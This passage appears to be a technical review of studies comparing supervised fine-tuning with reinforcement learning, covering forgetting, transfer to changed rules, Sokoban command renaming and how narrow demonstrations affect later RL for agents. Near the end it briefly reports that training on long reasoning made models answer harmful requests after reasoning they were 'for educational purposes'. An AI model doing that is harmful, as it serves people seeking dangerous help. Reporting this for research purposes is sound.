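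Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that RL with rewards of 0 or 1 converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one, even without a KL penalty. The proof covers idealised training on a finite set of outputs, so it does not rule out the loss of variety through sampling noise that Huang, Yan and colleagues derived for models trained on their own samples.

To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on unrelated older ones. As the new skill improved, RL left scores on the older tasks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

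They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, using a network small enough to train many times. It had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit that was also even or odd, so "2" was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. They trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

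The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence $D(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ between the original and the trained network, measured on the digits. A simple curve based on this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71 percent.

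This is a forward KL with the original network as its target, so it rises when a policy drops options. The proof concerns the reverse KL, which accounted for 93 percent of the variation on the digits, nearly as much as the forward KL.

Another experiment shows that RL is not essential for reducing forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which digit labels would solve the task perfectly with the least divergence from the original network. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did.

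Measurements by Huan and colleagues fit this account. On mathematics problems, one of their SFT models diverged from the base model by 0.372, compared with 0.084 for the RL model. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence was 0.283 for the SFT model and 0.019 for the RL model.

The account explains the retention of old skills better than it explains the navigation results. A model can stay close to its starting point and still write "north" when the new rule calls for "right", or it could move far from that point while learning to read the rule in its prompt.

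### An early peak during SFT

Chu and colleagues compared RL with the end of a long SFT run. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments but tested the model throughout training. They used the same Llama model as Chu and colleagues, plus Qwen-2.5-7B, on the text versions of the card game and the navigation task. They also added a third task, in which the models trained on matrix rank and were tested on determinants.

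Performance under the changed rules peaked early in SFT and then declined, while performance under the original rules kept improving. An earlier draft, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), gives exact scores for the changed card game. Llama solved 17.5 percent of hands at its peak, 9.0 percent at the end of SFT and 15.4 percent after RL. Qwen fell from 19.7 percent at its peak to 17.1 percent at the end of SFT, then returned to 19.7 percent after RL.

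Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restores what SFT has lost and rarely surpasses the best SFT checkpoint. The comparison favours that checkpoint, because they picked it for its score on the changed test. The test had 234 hands, so Llama's scores correspond to 41 correct hands at the best SFT checkpoint, 21 after further SFT and 36 after RL. Chance could easily explain the five-hand difference between the best SFT checkpoint and the RL model, but it is unlikely to explain the 20-hand loss during SFT.

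A developer who didn't know the new rule in advance would also struggle to stop training at the peak. Llama's peak came at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and the loss on ordinary test hands kept falling afterwards.

In the card game, RL restored Llama's performance only when it started from SFT checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, where the model already solved about 40 to 80 percent of ordinary hands. Jin and colleagues explain that RL needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn from. The pattern was similar for Qwen with GRPO. Of 16 SFT checkpoints, RL raised the changed-rule score when it started from the eight between 400 and 1,100 and lowered it when it started from the other eight. From checkpoint 1,500, RL specialised the model further, as more SFT would have, raising the ordinary score from 61.1 to 67.5 percent and cutting the changed-rule score from 14.1 to 7.7 percent.

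The pattern also appeared in a more typical training pipeline. Jin and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models with SFT on reasoning data and then RL on mathematics, and tested them on six benchmarks of science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.3 at its best, 51.1 after SFT and 54.6 after RL. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 46.4 to 42.0 after SFT, then rose to 43.6 after RL. Here the original model scored best, so SFT did not improve performance on these tasks at any stage.

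RL does not always preserve older skills, and it could do far more damage without earlier SFT. After 400 steps of GRPO starting from the original Qwen-2.5-7B, the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 33.9 to 15.2 and the safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5. Guessing among four options would give a science score of about 25, so the model may have stopped answering in the expected format. Huan and colleagues' RL run also had no SFT stage, but it improved scores on nearly every test.

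### What the comparisons hold fixed

None of these experiments changes only the training method:

| Study | What the two methods shared | What else differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chu and colleagues | SFT checkpoint, estimated computing cost | Single expert answers for SFT; error messages and retries for RL |
| Huan and colleagues | Base model, problems, number of passes | A teacher's solutions for SFT; 16 attempts per problem for RL; learning rates |
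| Shenfeld and colleagues | Starting model, prompts | Outside answers for SFT; the model's own answers for RL |
| Jin and colleagues | Model, task | RL came after SFT and added to it |

Chu and colleagues' successful runs compare RL after imitation with more imitation, so they give limited evidence about RL alone. All their RL runs from the original Llama model failed, because the model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program could not extract an answer. RL also failed to recover from a badly overtrained SFT checkpoint, whose accuracy under the new navigation rule was below 1 percent.

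Matching RL and SFT on compute also gives them different amounts of training, because RL uses much of its compute to generate attempts. Chu and colleagues estimate that each training token in the card game takes about three times as much compute with RL as with SFT. For the same compute, the SFT model therefore trained on about three times as many tokens after the shared checkpoint. If SFT performs best early and then declines, as Jin and colleagues found, matching on compute puts SFT at a disadvantage.

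Huan and colleagues instead gave both methods about one and a half passes over the problems. With 16 attempts per problem, RL would have drawn on roughly 1.1 million solutions, whereas SFT used the teacher's solutions about 70,000 times. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times the RL rate, which could by itself have moved the model further from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this problem by trying many settings for each method.

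They also separated two ways in which RL differs from SFT, the source of the answers and the use of wrong answers. On the science questions they compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No |
| SimPO | Outside | Yes |
| SFT | Outside | No |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh during training. It preserved older skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO resembled ordinary SFT, so the source of the answers mattered more than the penalty for wrong ones. Fresh sampling may not be necessary, since SFT on answers from a model that had already gone through RL also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Much of the difference between "imitation" and "RL" in these studies may therefore come from whether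 the data was off-policy or on-policy.

### RL agents in unfamiliar environments

Apart from navigation, these comparisons mostly involve single questions and answers. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (March 2026) tested RL on agents that work through many steps. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in five environments: the WebShop, ALFWorld and TextCraft simulators, SearchQA (question answering with a search engine) and BabyAI (a grid world). They had no SFT agents for comparison, so their results show how far RL transfers but not whether it transfers further than imitation.

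Reinforcement learning transferred well from easy to hard tasks within WebShop and within ALFWorld, but much less within SearchQA. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them before this training. Training the model on only an environment's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 in WebShop, from 21.4 to 89.7 in ALFWorld, and from 10.4 to 21.1 in SearchQA.

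RL also shortened the agents' runs. In BabyAI, the smaller model averaged 10.8 turns before training and 4.2 after training on the easy tasks. An agent that takes fewer detours is likely to vary its actions less, but this one also succeeded more often.

Transfer to other environments was weak. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, with the training environment on the left and the test environment across the top:

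| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the score rose by 41 points in the environment used for training and by 3.4 points in the others. For the smaller model, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points. Across both models, 12 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments fell.

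The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, which both depend on searching. The original model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box. After RL on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and extracted them from the results.

The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think this happened because the agent came to depend on BabyAI's lists of available actions. But the lists alone cannot explain the failure, because the smaller model trained with the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

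An RL agent can get stuck repeating itself even without recorded runs to copy, so rewarding the final result does not guarantee that an agent will try something new after a failure. In one SearchQA task, the agent trained on ALFWorld kept issuing nearly the same search and getting the same results. The agent trained on SearchQA also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific and found the answer.

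Xi and colleagues then trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 possible ordered pairs. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by only 2 points on average. Training in WebShop and then TextCraft worked especially well. The agent's WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3, and it reached 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone.

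Some training sequences gave worse results. The TextCraft score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after further training on SearchQA. An agent trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for one trained on BabyAI from the start. Scores could also fall in an environment the agent had not trained on. After training on ALFWorld, an agent scored 72.9 in BabyAI. Further training on WebShop lowered that score to 49.7, below the original model's 67.0.

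## Is the fault in imitation or in the demonstrations?

Chu and colleagues blamed SFT itself for the failures they saw under changed rules. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) repeats their conclusion and attributes memorisation to the structure of the training objective, not the quality of the data. But Chu and colleagues did not vary the rule during training. Later researchers kept the SFT loss and changed the demonstrations.

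### The part of the prompt that never changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. All the Sokoban demonstrations come from 6-by-6 grids with one box. A search program solved each puzzle, and each of the 3,981 training examples pairs one position with the program's next move. The prompt shows the position and lists the four commands up, down, left and right.

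For the test, Lin and colleagues renamed the commands with letters, numbers or a mixture of symbols, such as "*" for up and "M" for right. The prompt explained the new names. After SFT, Qwen solved 98 percent of puzzles with the original names and Llama solved 92 percent, but neither solved any with the new names.

An agent that scores zero may have lost the skill, or it may still be writing the old commands. To find out which, Lin and colleagues built a *fake environment*, in which the prompt tells the agent to write numbers but the simulator accepts only the old words. Qwen solved 93 percent of these puzzles and Llama 90 percent. Both still chose good moves, but they wrote "up" where the prompt asked for "1". This is firmer evidence of memorisation than a fall in scores, because it identifies the pattern that the agents reused.

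The four names were the same in every training prompt, so a model could reach the lowest possible loss without reading them. Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the models wrote a permitted command. This rate started high and dropped rapidly during training, so SFT had weakened an ability the original models had.

Llama showed the same pattern in the card game, solving 71 percent of ordinary hands and none when face cards counted as 5, but 68 percent when the prompt announced a new value and the scoring kept the old one. Qwen, by contrast, solved 61 percent of ordinary hands, 23 percent with face cards at 5, and only 1 percent when the change was only announced, so continued use of the old value cannot explain its drop in performance.

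*TaskFrame* (2026), a paper on a video-game agent, reports a related failure involving the wording of answers. Its developers fine-tuned a model to break tasks into steps, then tested it on 539 four-choice questions about clips from other recordings. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 51.2 to 39.5 percent. On the quarter of questions whose correct answers most resembled the training annotations, the fine-tuned model scored 76.1 percent and the original 70.1. On the least similar quarter, it scored 17.0 percent, compared with 35.6 for the original and 25 for guessing. The below-chance score suggests that the model was picking wrong answers because they sounded familiar. Tests on clips held out from the training recordings had not revealed the problem. The developers responded by describing each target in two styles and paraphrasing the instructions.

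### Random names and written reasoning

Lin and colleagues replaced the four names in each Sokoban example with four random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. A model that copied one of the four words without reading its meaning would be right only a quarter of the time, so ignoring the instructions now raised the loss. In other versions they added a chain of thought before each move. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved:

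| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | 10-by-10 grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes | Fake environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, moves only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 | 93 |
| SFT, random names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 | 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 | 3 |
| SFT, random names and reasoning | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 | 0 |
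| RL | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 | 0 |

Randomising the names nearly solved the renaming problem without changing the loss or the expert moves. Llama's results were similar, at 85 to 91 percent. A search program produced these demonstrations, so this part of the result does not depend on RL.

Random names did not help with harder puzzles, and Qwen did somewhat worse with them on larger grids. Reasoning helped on puzzles with two boxes, and combining it with random names gave the best results everywhere. But with reasoning and fixed names, Qwen scored 22 percent when the commands were symbols, so a model can write out its reasoning and still depend on familiar words.

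Penalising changes to the model's weights worked less well, although RL's advantage is usually attributed to keeping the model close to its starting point. Under the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48 to 67 percent of the renamed puzzles, and its success rate with the original names fell to 77 percent.

In the card game, reasoning helped more than varied face-card values. When the face cards counted as 5 or 7, varied values raised success to between 64 and 72 percent, while reasoning with fixed values raised it to between 90 and 93 percent. The difference was much larger under Chu and colleagues' changed rule, where the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. Varied values left Qwen at 7 percent and Llama at 6, while reasoning raised both to 86 percent and combining the two methods raised both to 89. The varied values that Lin and colleagues describe run from 7 to 10, so the models had no practice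 with larger numbers. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts "effectively" resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. Their results support this claim for renamed commands, but on the original card test the models also needed to learn how to work out an answer.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with the right data matches or surpasses RL. SFT wins by a large margin in Sokoban, but the RL agent was a weak baseline. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the search program's move and 0.1 for any other properly formatted move, even one that also led to a solution. The agent was therefore learning to match an expert's moves, as in imitation, and earned nothing extra for finding a different solution. The Llama version solved only 43 percent of puzzles with the original names, so it had hardly learned the task.

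The comparison with RL also depends on the training prompts. The paper has a single row of RL results and does not specify whether the command names were fixed or varied, and Lin and colleagues published RL datasets of both kinds. If the names were fixed, the matching SFT agent is the one trained with reasoning and fixed names. Qwen averaged 58 percent on the three renamed versions after that training and 67 percent after RL, so RL would have generalised slightly better. If the names were varied, the matching SFT figure is 98 percent, so imitation would have generalised much better.

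The card game is a better test because its reward depends on the equation being correct. Under Chu and colleagues' changed rule, Qwen solved 80 percent of hands with RL and Llama solved 76 percent, compared with 89 percent for the best SFT data. With five cards instead of four, Llama solved 37 percent with RL and 23 percent with SFT.

Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the reported tests. This inflates every method's scores and makes differences of a few points unreliable, but it can't explain a rise from zero to more than 80 percent.

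The reasoning in the demonstrations also came from RL. Lin and colleagues trained a separate model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on each task, sampled 16 answers to every prompt and kept the correct ones. Their best SFT agents were therefore copying an RL agent. This shows that imitation can pass on what a model has learned through RL, but not whether imitating demonstrations from other sources could have produced the same ability.

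### Longer training on better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested that possibility in mathematics. They reused Huan and colleagues' set-up, including the teacher and the base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. As in the earlier study, the model was better at mathematics and worse at following instructions after one pass over 20,480 verified solutions.

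They then trained for eight passes. Scores outside mathematics dipped and recovered, and most ended above those of the original model. Data of other kinds, with the same loss and schedule, gave very different results:

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Verified solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
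| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Lower-quality public solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

SFT improved skills that the data did not cover when the solutions were good, but made the model worse even at mathematics when they were poor. The SFT loss therefore does not always cause bad transfer.

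The recovery seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that performance under changed rules peaks early in SFT and then declines. But the two groups trained on different material, and Ren and colleagues argue that long reasoning takes more passes over the data to learn than short answers do. Ren and colleagues also produced a late decline by training for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate. Smaller models gained little from the same data and tended to write longer answers, which suggests that they had copied the style of the reasoning without its substance.

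### Matching the number of attempts

RL usually trains a model on far more solutions than SFT does. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics questions and tested it on 12 benchmarks from other areas, such as science, planning and Chinese-language exams. Their RL run used GRPO with eight attempts per question.

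The SFT solutions came from two sources, the larger Qwen3-14B and the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. The first datasets had one correct solution per question. The next had one for each of the roughly 10,000 questions that the model had solved at least once during RL. The third size matched the 39,623 correct attempts in the RL run. The largest matched all 138,264 attempts, including 98,641 with wrong final answers.

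| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Solutions | Average on the 12 benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| SFT, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, from Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT, from the RL-trained model | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |
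| RL | 138,264 | 43.8 |

SFT came close to RL with the correct attempts matched. With all attempts matched, it equalled RL, and the best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL. It is safer to treat that result as a tie, because the lead is about the size of the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, Hou and colleagues trained each model only once, and on Qwen3-8B-Base the best mixture scored 42.6 to RL's 42.5.

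The gain from mixing is also uncertain. Among the small datasets, a 90/10 mixture scored no better than the RL-trained model's solutions alone, the 70/30 mixture gained 1.4 points, and a 50/50 mixture lost 3.3. The best proportion changed to 90/10 for the large datasets and to 50/50 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Hou and colleagues chose the best mixture each time using the same benchmarks they report, which makes a lucky result more likely.

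The source of the solutions mattered more. Moving from the small dataset to the largest added 5.0 points when the solutions came from the RL-trained model, but only 1.8 when they came from Qwen3-14B. Even with the largest dataset, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions was 7.1 points behind RL. This gap was smaller on Qwen3-8B-Base, at 2.8 points.

SFT on 138,264 answers from an RL-trained model is close to copying that model, and the resulting model scored almost exactly the same as the original. Foster and colleagues' theory predicts this when the learner can represent the expert and has enough of its demonstrations. The match in scores is good evidence that the SFT loss can preserve general skills, but producing these demonstrations still required RL.

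The wrong answers did no harm. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 of them with new correct solutions, the average fell from 43.7 to 43.4. Two larger models rated the intermediate steps right or mostly right in 82 and 91 percent of a sample of the wrong solutions. Zeng and colleagues' results with unfiltered data suggest that an agent's failed runs may be less useful.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether the larger datasets helped only because training took longer. They trained on half, a quarter or an eighth of the solutions, repeated two, four or eight times, and general reasoning got worse. Ren and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their study, eight passes over 2,500 solutions beat one pass over 20,000, by 59.9 to 46.8 on the science questions. But they varied the number of questions, while Hou and colleagues kept the same questions and varied the number of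 solutions to each. Ren and colleagues' long solutions may also be harder to learn in one pass. The larger set gave the best results for Hou and colleagues when the total amount of training stayed the same, and for Ren and colleagues when the number of passes did.

### Scores below chance

Some of Hou and colleagues' scores are too low to measure knowledge. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question, so guessing should earn about 10 percent. The original Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2, the RL model 45.7, and the models trained on small SFT datasets between 0.7 and 21.3. The model that learned from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1, probably because it gave answers in a form the scoring program could not read or did not reach an answer. Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer model, scored 55.2 on this benchmark in Ren and colleagues' tests before any fine-tuning and 69.5 after SFT on mathematics.

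Hou and colleagues report no check of answer formats. Their individual scores for the small datasets do make it possible to recalculate the averages without MMLU-Pro and its offshoot MMLU-Pro+, where the same models also scored below what guessing would earn:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All 12 benchmarks | Without the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
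| SFT, from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

On the other ten benchmarks, SFT on one solution per question was already close to RL. On the planning benchmark, which is closest to an agent's work, SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions beat RL by 58.0 to 50.1. Most of the gap that the larger datasets closed may therefore have come from two tests on which the SFT models rarely gave a usable answer. Hou and colleagues publish only averages for the larger datasets, so the size of this effect is unknown. Failing to answer in the required form is different from being unable to reason outside mathematics, though it still matters for agents, whose commands must have an exact format.

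### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they include more unusual ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution and found 138 methods, from percentages to the Chinese remainder theorem. A few were very common and many were rare. As the number of solutions per question rose from one to eight, the data covered more of the rare methods, and the trained models used those methods more often.

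Part of the rise in coverage comes from how coverage is defined. Hou and colleagues count a method as covered once it appears at least 100 times. A method that appears 50 times in the small dataset would appear about 400 times in a dataset eight times as large, so it would become covered even if its share of the data stayed the same.

They then tested the idea directly by training a model only on solutions that used the commonest methods, and comparing it with a model trained on the full range:

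| Answers that used a rare method | Common methods only | Full range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro, all answers | 455 | 550 |
| MMLU-Pro, correct answers | 40 | 108 |
| MMLU-Pro+, all answers | 431 | 589 |
| MMLU-Pro+, correct answers | 21 | 84 |

Training on rare methods made the model use them 21 percent more on the first test and 37 percent more on the second. The number of correct answers using these methods rose far more, because their accuracy increased from 9 to 20 percent on the first test and from 5 to 14 percent on the second. The model could have become more skilled with the rare methods or better at answering in general. These are also the two benchmarks with the suspiciously low scores, so better formatting could have contributed.

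A theorem in the same paper shows how rare methods could matter in principle. In its model, each training question has $K$ correct answers, each reached by a different method, and the prompt contains a cue for every method. One method is common in the demonstrations and the rest are rare. The test prompts contain a cue for only one method, so only that method's answer is correct. This is like a kitchen where two routes to the sink worked during training and one is now blocked.

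On the training questions, SFT and RL both become accurate. SFT concentrates on the common answer, however, while RL gives every correct answer a probability of about $1/K$. If $p$ is a method's share of the demonstrations, the results on the test prompts are:

- After RL, the chance of error is at most of the order of $1/K^3$ for every method.
- After SFT, the same holds for methods with $p \ge 1/\log K$.
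- After SFT, the chance of a correct answer is at most one half for methods with $p \le 1/K$.

With 1,000 methods, the two thresholds are about 14.5 percent and 0.1 percent. At most six methods can each have 14.5 percent of the demonstrations, so the positive result for SFT covers very few of them, and the theorem does not cover methods whose shares fall between the thresholds. The theorem depends on each method's share, not on the number of examples, so adding data in the same proportions would not change which methods it covers. It therefore supports balancing the demonstrations more directly than it supports collecting more of them.

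Its assumptions also favour RL. The network has one attention layer, with the mapping from cues to answers built in, and learns only where to attend, in a single large update. The RL update uses the exact average reward, without the sampling noise that can make real RL lose variety.

### What remains of the case against imitation

The Sokoban experiment shows that agents can fail completely with new command names because the old names never changed in training. Ordinary SFT on varied names largely prevents this. Chu and colleagues' explanation, that the SFT objective causes the failure regardless of the data, therefore cannot be right for this kind of change.

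Critics can still object that the developer has to know what to vary. Training with random names taught Qwen to read a list of commands but did not prepare it for larger grids, and training with varied card values did not prepare either model for numbers above 10. Similarly, neither Lv and colleagues' altered tool runs nor their RL training prepared the agent for a new order of tools.

A second objection is that a model may learn less from another model's demonstrations than from its own. Even when given as many solutions as RL had attempts, Qwen2.5-7B learned much less from Qwen3-14B than from its own RL-trained version. Ren and colleagues got broad gains from an outside teacher, with a stronger base model and longer training, so the problem isn't universal. Some developers try to reduce it by changing the demonstrations. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu,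 Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use the model's own correct answers where it has them and otherwise have it rewrite the reference solution in its own way.

Good demonstrations can also teach a model bad habits. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematical reasoning made their models less safe, much more so than training on the same solutions without the reasoning. The models would answer a harmful request after reasoning, for example, that it was "for educational purposes".

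These remedies require very different amounts of work and computation. A short program can put random names into existing recordings, if the developer can also translate the commands. Adding reasoning takes more. Lin and colleagues needed an RL run for each task and then about 64,000 sampled answers for Sokoban and 160,000 for the card game. Hou and colleagues made up to 128 attempts at a question to get one correct solution, and their best datasets required a finished RL run. They compared methods trained on the same number of solutions, but didn't count the computation used to produce the SFT data. A developer who wants only one model could keep the RL-trained one. Copying it makes more sense when several models will learn from the same data, or as preparation for further RL. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) found in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* that varied solution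 routes help with such preparation.

An agent's attempts can cause harm. A mathematics model can try a question 128 times and discard the failures, but an agent on a live website may place an order or delete a file with each attempt. Sokoban is the only task in these experiments that takes many steps, and its agents act in a tiny simulated world.

None of these experiments measured action entropy either. Lin and colleagues' demonstrations give one correct move for each position, whatever the commands are called, so an agent could understand every renamed command and still always push a box along the same path. Showing all the optimal moves kept Qwen3-8B's play more varied in board games, but that requires a solver that can list them, and few real agent tasks have one.

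## Does narrow imitation limit later reinforcement learning?

Agent developers often follow SFT with RL, which can only reinforce actions the model tries. A policy narrowed by imitation may therefore score well after SFT but give RL few different actions to reinforce.

### When eight attempts teach nothing

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. With eight attempts that earn 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantages are:

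| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard task has a large effect, while eight equal rewards have none.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a group with both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

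This is 99 percent when $p$ is 0.5, 57 percent when it is 0.1 and 8 percent when it is 0.01. Two agents with the same SFT score can therefore differ in how much GRPO can learn from them. If an agent has an even chance of solving each task, it solves half of its tasks on average, and GRPO can learn from 99 percent of its groups. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks and never solves the rest has the same average, but GRPO can learn from none of its groups.

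The same arithmetic applies to a single choice of command. Suppose only command B works in a new task. If the model chooses B with probability 0.3, a group of eight attempts includes B at least once 94 percent of the time. If SFT has pushed the probability down to 0.01, that falls to 8 percent, and at 0.001 to 0.8 percent. RL can still find B if it runs for long enough, so narrowing slows learning well before it becomes severe enough to prevent it.

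Varied actions help reinforcement learning only when they lead to different rewards. An agent that alternates between two useless commands fails every time, and one that phrases the same command in eight ways gets the same reward each time.

### Why SFT usually comes first

A model without SFT can have the same problem, because all its attempts may fail. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, explain that SFT familiarises weaker models with the tasks and with the *harness*, the software that runs the agent's commands and returns the results, so that some of their attempts succeed. The output format alone can determine whether attempts succeed, as it did in Chu and colleagues' failed RL runs from the original Llama model.

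The benefit can be large. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, applied GRPO to Qwen3 base models on logic puzzles, either directly or after SFT on correct solutions to a different collection of puzzles. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved:

| Base model | RL only | SFT, then RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8 | 8.4 |
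| 1.7 billion | 2.8 | 13.1 |
| 4 billion | 8.0 | 49.5 |
| 8 billion | 15.0 | 53.3 |

Stronger models may not need imitation training before RL. Yao, Pang and colleagues applied RL directly to newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all improved. Scale AI's *Scaling enterprise agent performance with reinforcement learning via verifiable feedback loops* lists a strong starting model among four conditions for successful RL on business agents.

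Developers also choose tasks that will produce some successes. Yao, Pang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 try each of their training environments twice and removed those it never solved.

Larger open-weight models also go through both SFT and RL. *PivotRL*, a paper on more efficient RL for agents, reports that NVIDIA uses the paper's method in agent training for Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. After SFT, the model scored 12.87 on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing software, and 23.33 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. On coding tasks, the method was about as accurate as RL on complete runs but needed a quarter as many turns.

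Outsiders can rarely tell how varied the demonstrations used to train such agents are. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) note in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* that developers of leading terminal agents have disclosed little about their training data mixtures.

### Narrow and diverse demonstrations

In August 2026, Yao, Pang and colleagues reported a direct test of how the choice of demonstrations affects later RL. They trained Qwen3-8B to work in a computer terminal and averaged its scores over four benchmarks with 589 tasks in total. They compared four starting points for RL:

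- SFT on 13,600 narrow demonstrations, mainly from two sources
- SFT on 13,600 demonstrations drawn at random from a diverse collection
- SFT on the whole diverse collection of 78,000
- no SFT

In the narrow demonstrations, the agent often moved through folders and wrote files, but it almost never ran Python code, ran tests or installed software.

Yao, Pang and colleagues found that models trained on the narrow set and on the diverse set of the same size had comparable scores after SFT. After the same RL on about 3,500 environments, the model trained on the diverse set scored substantially higher. RL without SFT gave the worst result of the four. Their final recipe used the whole diverse collection and added a small penalty for repeated commands during RL. This raised the average score from 5.7 for the original model to 12.5 after SFT and 19.4 after RL. Another group's 8-billion-parameter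 agent, trained with RL alone on more environments and in a different harness, averaged 14.6 on the same benchmarks, so skipping SFT does not always lead to very poor results.

The amount of data cannot explain the gap, since the two smaller sets were the same size. They differed in the skills they covered, not in how many good commands they showed for the same situation. An agent that has never learned to install software may fail every attempt at a task that requires it, even if its policy is varied. The gap is therefore good evidence that demonstrations should cover many skills, but only indirect evidence that action-space collapse harms RL.

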